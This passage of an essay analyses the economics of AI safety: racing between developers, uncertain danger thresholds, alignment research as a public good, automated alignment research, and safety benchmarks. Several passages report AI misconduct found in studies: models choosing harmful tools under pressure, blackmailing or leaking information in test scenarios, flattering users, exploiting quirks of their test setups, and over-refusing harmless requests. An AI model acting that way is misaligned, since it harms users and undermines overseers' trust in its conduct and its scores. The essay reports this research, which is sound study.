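Part of the reason is that equal cuts in hazard don't add equal amounts of safety. At full speed, each of the three developers contributes about 0.46 to the cumulative hazard, and the world has a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If one developer removed all of its hazard and the others didn't react, the chance would rise to 40%. A second would raise it to 63%, and the third to 100%, so the first adds 15 percentage points and the last adds 37. Measured in hazard, the lone developer in Gan's example achieves about 40% of the common rule's reduction, rather than 27%, so its restraint is less futile than it seemed.

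The rivals might also speed up. For small changes, they slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is less. With three developers the threshold is 3, the same ratio Gan uses. If the prize were slightly smaller, a small act of restraint would therefore make rivals speed up.

### Why safer research can mean a faster race

Gan also raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25%. Racing developers respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

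If safety research instead became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But racing developers would raise their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. They lose about a quarter of the gain because there is less hazard left to remove, which makes a month of delay worth less to them. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, does not slow the race in this model.

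This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which faster progress on safety makes restraint easier by shortening the wait for safety to catch up. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole takeoff, so they can't slow down temporarily. Better safety research still lowers the risk in all of Gan's examples, but by less than it would if it didn't affect the speed developers choose.

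### Publishing everything at once

Developers would also slow down to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve a developer's chance of winning the prize. One developer's extra research would bring the end of the takeoff forward for everyone. For each month saved, the total hazard would rise by the full V, while the developer would gain only r from being paid sooner. The developer would therefore stop speeding up where V = r, as under the common rule. Sharing findings weakens the incentive to do research, which is usually a drawback but here makes the race safer.

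The result depends on developers publishing all their research immediately. Gan notes that a delay would give the publishing developer a head start, that secret research would bring back the reason to race, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out criminals who might misuse published findings. It supports openness among developers who face the same incentives, but it doesn't show that sharing dangerous findings with the whole world would be safe.

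### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes that hazards add up, so his results aren't evidence that they do. He also divides a fixed total hazard equally among developers, so an extra developer adds no danger by itself. When he instead gives each developer its own fixed hazard, total risk still rises with the number of developers across the range he calculates, one to five.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), and are judgments about a possible future. Gan then chooses κ so that developers in the model spend 50% on capability research. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the contribution from κ needed to produce this assumed speed. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a real company. The *International AI Safety Report* supports the general idea, warning that a company can lose market share by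 delaying a release for more testing, but it gives no estimate of the loss.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% and a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. The prize then explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and indifference to others' losses would already push developers beyond the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

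The paper is a preprint with no indication of peer review. Its algebra supports the direction of the results better than their size. As long as faster research raises the value of a month, developers who ignore part of the danger and compete for a prize will go faster than they would under a common rule. Whether the difference is 51 months or five depends on inputs nobody knows.

### How many have to take part?

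A common rule needs enough participants to work, which is one kind of threshold. The supply of advanced chips shows that the number of participants needed can be small. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier systems, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. An agreement among a few suppliers and their governments could therefore slow many developers, including some outside the agreement.

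The number of suppliers needed depends on whether they can replace one another. TSMC can't easily replace ASML's machines, so ASML alone could delay the expansion of advanced chip production. But a buyer that Nvidia turns away might go to another chip designer, so an agreement among designers has to cover most of them.

Suppose four competing suppliers produce 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the world's advanced chips, and a developer needs 25% of them to build a dangerous system. An agreement to refuse such projects works if the suppliers outside it together produce less than 25%. The largest supplier therefore has to join, along with either the second-largest or both of the small ones. A supplier that isn't needed can stay out and sell to the customers the others refuse, so each of the three smaller suppliers would prefer that the others complete the agreement, as in the three-country threshold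 game.

The threshold can also move. If better methods halve the number of chips a developer needs, the two largest suppliers and at least one small one have to join. An agreement about new sales also doesn't remove the chips already in data centres. Nobody knows what the 25% in this example should really be, because it depends on how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous.

### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

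A danger level is a different kind of threshold, the capability level beyond which a catastrophe becomes likely. If developers knew exactly where it was, each would have a strong selfish reason to stop just short of it. The threshold experiments suggest that this reason weakens when the level is uncertain, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* describes the result as a return to the prisoners' dilemma.

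Suppose the danger level lies somewhere in the next 20 steps of progress, with each step equally likely to cross it. If it is crossed, each of two developers would lose 100. Each step is worth 8 to the leader and nothing to the other developer. The first step has a 5% chance of disaster, so the leader expects to lose 5 and gain 8, and takes it, even though the two developers together expect to lose 10. Each safe step leaves fewer possible locations for the danger level, which makes the next step riskier. The ninth would carry a risk of about 8.3%, so the leader stops after eight. Those eight steps carry a total disaster risk of 40%, although the two developers together would have done best if the leader had taken none.

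*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race of this kind between two firms that can each stop for good. Only the more capable firm can cross the unknown level, so risks don't add up across firms, but they do accumulate with each step the leader takes. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the chance of catastrophe from further progress exceeds the percentage by which that progress would raise a firm's profits. For example, they would stop if another month's progress raised profits by 3% and carried a 4% risk of catastrophe. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would, so ending competition wouldn't remove all the danger.

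If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a catastrophe is certain. The outcome also depends on trust in a version of the model where each firm would rather stop at once if the other did. The firms race until catastrophe if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, but they can stop immediately if they trust each other more. Faster detection can make stopping immediately harder at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

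Research might narrow the range in which the threshold could lie, but a rough warning may not be enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found that groups had a 42% chance of avoiding a simulated catastrophe when the threshold was very uncertain, compared with 90% when they knew it from the start. The chance was 38% for groups given a vague warning halfway through and 61% for those given a precise one, but the difference between 61% and 42% was not statistically significant.

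People may also add to the uncertainty. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty inherent in a system, which research can reduce at a cost, from uncertainty caused by misinformation. A developer that wants to release an AI system has a reason to dispute evidence that the danger level is near, so even good research may not persuade rivals that the developer will stop.

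### Telling added risks from shared ones

The models so far assume a rule for combining risks. Conitzer's distinction between additive and non-additive risks suggests a way to test that rule, which is to check whether developers' systems fail for the same reason. The risks add up if the systems fail for unrelated reasons, but a second developer adds little risk if the systems share one flaw.

To see how much two developers' systems share the same flaws, testers could give both the same large set of difficult situations. If each system fails in 10% of them for unrelated reasons, both will fail in about 1% and at least one will fail in about 19%. If they share all their flaws, both will fail in the same 10%. Developers use similar methods and learn from each other, so the actual overlap is probably between these extremes. If one developer's fix worked equally well on other developers' systems,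 that would also suggest a common flaw. But small failures in tests may not have the same causes as a catastrophe.

A record of safe training runs is also evidence about whether risks add up. Suppose experts think a new training method has a 10% chance of causing a disaster the first time anyone uses it. If the method is either always disastrous or always safe, one safe run shows that it is safe, and the total risk stays at 10% however many runs follow. If each run has its own independent 10% risk, ten runs carry a total risk of 65%. Ten safe runs are therefore about 2.6 times as likely if the risk is shared (90%) as if it adds up (35%). In practice, developers rarely repeat the same experiment ten times, because they keep changing their methods and building more capable systems.

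Misuse is easier to study because it is common and its victims can report it. For example, criminals might use developer A's models in 300 of the 400 attacks of one type each year. If A blocks this use, investigators can check whether the yearly total falls to about 100. If it stays near 400, the criminals have probably moved to developer B.

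## Can one research breakthrough make everyone safe?

A research discovery could reduce the danger from every developer, whether their risks add up or come from a shared flaw. If one team found a reliable way to make AI systems pursue what people intend, every other developer could copy it, and it wouldn't matter how many other teams had failed. This is the argument for treating alignment research as a best-shot public good.

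Like a vaccine, an alignment method protects people only if it reaches those who need it. That requires three conditions:

- The method works on systems other than the one its inventors tested, including more powerful ones.
- Its owner shares it, despite any commercial or security reasons to keep it secret.
- Other developers accept the cost of using it.

Researchers call this cost the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". It includes extra training costs and any loss of performance. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that a huge variety of developers would have to adopt a method, which would happen only if the tax were low and AI researchers understood the risks well. Someone would also have to detect misaligned systems built without the method.

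### Discovery times adoption

Let qᵢ be the share of a system's catastrophic risk that research team i's method would remove, and let aⱼ be how fully developer j uses the best method, from 0 to 1. If the least protected developer determines the danger, the share of risk removed is

max(q₁, …, qₙ) × min(a₁, …, aₘ)

The maximum is over all n research teams, while the minimum is over only the m developers that could cause a catastrophe. A company whose systems are harmless can therefore ignore the method without making anyone less safe.

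Suppose developers A, B and C each have a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the best safety method would remove 95% of that risk if fully adopted. A and B adopt it fully, but C thinks it makes its systems too slow and adopts it only at a level of 0.1. By the formula, the method then removes only 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of the risk. Perfecting the method would raise this to 10%, while persuading C to raise its adoption to 0.2 would double it to 19%. A cruder method that would remove 60% of the risk if fully adopted, but is easy enough for all three to adopt at 0.9, would achieve a 54% reduction.

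As before, the minimum is exactly right only if the developers' risks overlap completely. The table compares the world's risk of catastrophe in that case with its risk if the three risks are independent.

| | Risks overlap completely | Risks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 20% | 48.8% |
| Excellent method, C barely uses it | 18.1% | 19.7% |
| Cruder method, all three mostly use it | 9.2% | 25.1% |

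If the risks overlap, C still fails in nearly every case where A and B would have failed, so protecting A and B achieves little and the cruder method is much better. If the risks are independent, protecting A and B helps whatever C does, and the excellent method is better. A funder choosing between a more effective method and a cheaper one would therefore need to know how much the developers' systems have in common.

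### Why pay for several teams?

Nobody knows which team will find a method that works. If each team has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five teams and 65% for ten. Each extra team adds less than the one before. The first adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds about 4.

The teams' results may not be independent, though. Suppose they all assume that good behaviour learned in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. If the assumption is false, they all fail. In the table, each team's own chance of success stays at 10% while the chance that the assumption is true varies.

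| | 1 team | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent teams | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Shared assumption, 50% likely to be true | 10% | 34% | 45% |
| Shared assumption, 20% likely to be true | 10% | 19% | 20% |

In the last row, going from five teams to ten adds less than one percentage point. Adding one team that doesn't rely on the assumption, and has its own 10% chance, would add eight points.

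Current alignment techniques seem to share many weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how they could fail and finds that three techniques with a low safety tax share almost all of their failure modes. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. All but one of the techniques it compares could fail if alignment training doesn't carry over to new situations.

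Two techniques with fewer weaknesses have a high safety tax, and the paper predicts that private companies will avoid them for fear of falling behind. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposal to build systems that explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. The research that most raises the chance of a discovery may therefore produce the methods that developers are least willing to adopt. The comparison of weaknesses is a judgment about how the techniques would fail, because nobody has tried them on a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

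### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now make many more research attempts than human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and help with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on a small open-weight model and shared the results.

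The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's results and perfect results. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of this gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck.

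This is good evidence that discovery is getting cheaper for failures that a test can measure, but weaker evidence that the methods would transfer to the most capable systems. The original models had two to seven billion weights, so even a model 4.7 times larger is small by frontier developers' standards.

An earlier experiment shows how a method can fail to transfer. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested only one method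 this way, so the failure may not be typical, but Anthropic warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

The August study had more success with a commercial model when an agent worked on it directly. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for training data that would improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The best data raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This was a new search on a new model, so it doesn't show that a finished method can be copied from one system to another.

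The winning methods also seemed to make models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell. A developer whose customers expect a model to follow instructions might therefore refuse to use these methods.

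Also, 150 attempts by agents are not equivalent to the work of 150 independent teams. When the agents worked on flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique. Variety made no clear difference to the scores in August, but in the earlier experiment, agents made much less progress when Anthropic didn't give them different starting points.

### What has spread so far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of an alignment method that spread between companies. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version, which trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own models. Chen and colleagues note that Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat alone.

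The method met all three conditions. It worked on many systems, its inventors published it, and developers had a commercial reason to adopt it because it made chatbots much more useful. Its alignment tax was in effect negative, so we can learn little from its success about whether developers would adopt a method that makes their products worse. Its spread also gave the leading developers' systems some of the same weaknesses. For example, people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to flatter. When everyone adopts the same imperfect method, each system becomes safer, but the systems become more likely to fail in the same ways.

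Developers have also shared tools. Anthropic released the software behind the August study so that others can use it to align their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released an agent, described in *A3* (2026), that reduces flattery, political bias and some other failures with little human help. Releasing these tools lets other developers adopt them, but it doesn't show that the least careful developer has done so.

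In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Such exchanges spread knowledge of flaws, which is useful even when no fix exists. But both companies volunteered, and in the two-stage formula the result depends on the developer least likely to volunteer.

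### Would one country pay for the research?

If a country gained enough from safety research, it could pay for all of it and still come out ahead, like the large member of Olson's privileged group. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether this is true of the United States. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and calculate the benefit as follows:

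1. The programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
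5. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme would therefore be worth its cost to the United States even if it saved nobody abroad. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. But the calculation starts from a judgment. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

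They don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI safety. They calculate that spending $10 billion on it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. In another of their examples, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs $1 trillion. On the cautious assumptions, the United States would lose by paying for this alone, but a coalition could gain by sharing the cost.

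Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. How much to spend also depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main example:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction within ten years.
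- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33% of them, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

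Jones treats the country as a single decision-maker and doesn't model foreign developers, but adoption abroad could change his answer. The best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9% if spending could remove only 20% of the risk instead of half, and to zero if it could remove only 10%. Suppose American research could remove half of the risk if every developer used the results, but the least willing developer adopts them only to a level of 0.2. By the two-stage formula, the research can then remove only a tenth of the risk, so the United States would do best to spend nothing on it. Paying that developer to adopt existing methods might be a better use of the money.

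Actual spending is probably far below these estimates, though reliable totals are hard to find. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that spending falls short of Jones's results by a factor of more than a thousand. The lowest figure in the range it gives is 1% of US GDP, or about $290 billion a year, so the claim implies that spending was below $290 million. This is weak evidence, because the source is a forum post written with the help of AI, and it equates 8% of GDP with $1.5 trillion, which is closer to 5%. As an example of public funding, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and their spending could change the total considerably.

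A country may not pay alone even when it would gain by doing so, as the United States showed with smallpox eradication. AI companies have even less reason to pay the full amount, since most of the people they endanger are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### What if every new system needs new work?

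The best-shot case assumes that researchers can solve the problem once and for all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that they can't, because human values are too loosely specified to give AI systems a complete target, and even with a target, no method could guarantee success in general. AI systems may also change the preferences by which people judge them. The paper concludes that safety requires continuous observation, adaptation, and institutions that can withstand failures. It adds that systems that are each well aligned can still cause harm together, in which case everyone adopting a good method would not be enough.

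These arguments are stronger against a guarantee of safety than against a method that removes most of the risk. Developers don't need a proof that covers every possible system to make their next one safer. More capable systems may fail in new ways, which is a more practical reason to expect safety work to continue. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, which would make experiments much slower than the 30-minute runs in their study.

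Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of finding an adequate method in time for each new generation of AI systems. Their chance of succeeding for ten generations in a row is only about 35%. A backup team would help a lot. If a second, independent team also had a 90% chance each time, the chance that at least one team succeeds would rise to 99% per generation and about 90% over all ten.

The need for continuing work also limits who can contribute. A university team might discover a general principle, but only people with access to a new system can look for its flaws before release. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that an international safety project could struggle to get this access. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related argument from supporters of rapid development, who say that if alignment researchers need more powerful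 systems to study, slowing AI development also slows their work. That would weaken the case for a pause, but researchers can still learn a lot from existing systems, as the August study did with small models.

A single discovery can also lead to continuing work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was one discovery, but developers keep collecting new ratings to train new models. Automated research could spread the same way, with each developer copying the software once and running it on every new system. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost under $1,000, not counting the chips used for training. But the agents can only improve what a test measures, so somebody has to notice each new kind of failure and write a test for it before the agents can work on it.

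## What do those who invest in safety keep for themselves?

Once someone has written a test for a new kind of failure, everyone who builds, buys or regulates AI systems can use it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the makers of such tests capture only a fraction of their value, so the world gets too few of them. A company that makes its own chatbot more reliable keeps much more of the benefit, because its customers will pay for reliability. Most safety work falls between these two cases and is an impure public good. The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed such goods with a joint-products model, in which each unit of effort produces both a private benefit for the contributor and a public benefit for everyone.

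### How a private share changes the incentive

In the three-country summation game, a contribution cost 6 and produced 12 in total benefits. Suppose the players are now three AI developers, and that a developer keeps a share s of those 12 for itself. The rest is public and worth the same to each of the three. The developer's own benefit is then

12s + 12(1 − s)/3 = 4 + 8s

| Private share | Developer's own benefit | Gain after paying 6 | Benefit to the other two together |
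|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| 25% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 12 | 6 | 0 |

If the private share is above 25%, the developer does the work whatever the others do. With 100 beneficiaries instead of three, the share would have to be almost 50%, because the developer would get only a hundredth of the public part. The larger group is more realistic, since most of the people safety work protects are not developers.

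Private benefits also make weakest-link goods easier to provide. In the earlier weakest-link game, a country would contribute only if it was at least 71% sure that each of the other two would. If contributing also brought it a private benefit of 4, it would need to be only 41% sure. With a private benefit above 6, it would contribute even if it expected to be the only one.

The drawback is that developers choose the safety work that benefits them most. Suppose a developer can spend 6 on making its product more reliable, which brings it 5 in extra sales and is worth 2 to each of the three developers. Or it can spend the 6 on research into catastrophic failures, which is worth 5 to each developer but brings no sales. The developer gains 7 from reliability and 5 from the research, so it chooses reliability, although the research is worth 15 in total and reliability only 11. If a government paid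 2 towards either project, both would be profitable, but a developer with enough staff for only one would still choose reliability. To change that choice, the government would have to pay more than 2 towards the research and nothing towards reliability.

### What developers can expect to gain

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of these private benefits in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The three authors, then at OpenAI, expected markets, liability law and regulation to reward AI companies for safety, but more weakly than in other industries. A safe product attracts customers, protects the company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and burdensome rules. But the company also pays for testing, gives up some profitable products and may lose the advantage of being first. They acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage, since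 later entrants can learn from the leader's research. They also think that many people in AI companies care about more than profit, so an analysis based on profit alone is a worst case.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues doubted that they could, because a buyer can't inspect a complex AI system any more than a passenger can inspect an aircraft's software. Buyers do seem to want reliable systems. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names concerns about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. But test scores may not help buyers much. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models and found that the tests ranked the same models differently. One test asks a model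 to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on it, higher than five models that could tell safe records from unsafe ones.

The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions planted by an attacker. An agent can do well on AgentHarm because it lacks the skill to finish the task, so a customer who bought the model with the best score might not get the safest one. Developers would then have more reason to improve the score than to improve safety.

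Insurers have specialists who could judge safety better than most customers, so a developer with good safeguards might pay lower premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments would in effect create a joint venture in safety research if they required AI companies to join a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. But it predicts that insurers are unlikely to pay for speculative new techniques that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. This prediction is based on insurers' incentives rather than evidence of what they have funded. If it is right, insurance would also shift safety research towards profitable work.

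Courts can raise the private return to safety by making developers pay for harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Later that year, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Politicians and regulators were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

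Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it bears at most 1% of the risk it creates, and possibly less if the catastrophe destroys the courts that would make it pay.

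Investing in safety can also bring influence over rules. If a developer's procedure becomes the standard, the developer can carry on as before while its rivals have to change. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that both companies and states have used international standard-setting to advance their own interests. This influence gives them a reason to help write standards, but the resulting standards may favour those who wrote them more than they protect the public.

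### When safety work makes AI more capable

Some safety work benefits a developer by making its AI system more capable, an effect called a capability spillover. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can make a model better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. A model that does what its developer intends is easier to sell, and the profits can pay for training a more powerful one. Safety research can also produce ideas for better models. One team said it couldn't have developed its method for handling longer texts without inspiration from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Guest and his co-authors suspect that such accidental discoveries matter little overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

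Safety work can also make a product less useful. For example, the training methods that Anthropic's agents found seemed to make models worse at following instructions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models and found that those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Stricter refusals may protect the public but drive away customers, in which case their private benefit is negative.

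Spillovers also complicate regulation. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that spillovers change the cost of a safety rule, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

### The "Safetywashing" study

If capability and safety scores rise together, a developer can present a more capable model as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how many safety tests allow this. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety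 test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 0.29 |
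| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the safety tests in the first four rows correlated with capability at least as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. The correlation also depended on how a property was measured. Of their two measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), one had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other 0.20.

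The study shows that more capable models get higher scores on many safety tests. It doesn't show a spillover, in which safety research makes models more capable. The improvement in safety can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. But commercial developers will probably make that improvement anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that the creators of new safety tests report how closely the results correlate with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

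### Later tests

Newer studies support the general warning, but not the idea that the relationship is fixed for each kind of safety. The relationship has changed most clearly for sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, as the 2024 correlation would suggest, but that the larger Gemini 3.0 models were slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one.

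Small samples can also mislead. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between general knowledge and correctly recognising harmless records was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse on a different test, which put them in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44.

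*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities. The researchers gave each model a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task, made the safe tool return errors, and added pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. General capability was a poor predictor of how often a model chose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 16% of cases when the tool had an alarming name and 59% when it had a harmless-sounding one, although the warnings about its effects stayed the same.

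*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 open models of different sizes on robot planning, measuring their ability to make workable plans separately from their ability to make safe ones. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of workable plans rose by 27 percentage points and the share of safe plans by 12. But a separate measure of the models' attention to safety rose by only 4.5 points. The larger models produced more safe plans mostly because they produced more plans that worked.

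### Which alignment work should the public pay for?

Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund the alignment work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it makes AI systems more useful. Companies already have good reasons to make their systems more useful, so public money for that purpose may only replace private money. Competition discourages companies from spending on reducing large-scale risks, and progress there is harder to see. Guest and colleagues' suggestions include detecting unusual behaviour, making AI systems less inclined to seek power, and deliberately creating small examples of dangerous failures to study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the list, and Guest and colleagues recommend consulting outside experts about each project.

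The ratio is most helpful for judging whether a company would do the work anyway. A high ratio alone doesn't make a project worth funding. A project that removes a tiny risk without making AI any more useful would have an infinite ratio, but one that removes a large risk and also helps customers might do far more good.

Guest and colleagues also warn that alignment work can increase risk. It can speed up capability research, create a false sense of security, or help a malicious developer by making its system obey more reliably. It can also push a system into what they call a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else.

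Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to the world, including the developer. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 50 and the world 500. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20% (10/50), but the release is good for the world only if the chance is below 4% (20/500). If alignment work lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and the world gains 20 but can expect to lose 50. If further work lowers the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to 10 and the release becomes worthwhile for the world. Guest and his co-authors therefore want regulators to be able to block a release when the risk is low enough for the developer to go ahead but still too high for the world. They consider alignment work extremely valuable and don't conclude that governments should stop funding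 it.

### When does sharing safety work do harm?

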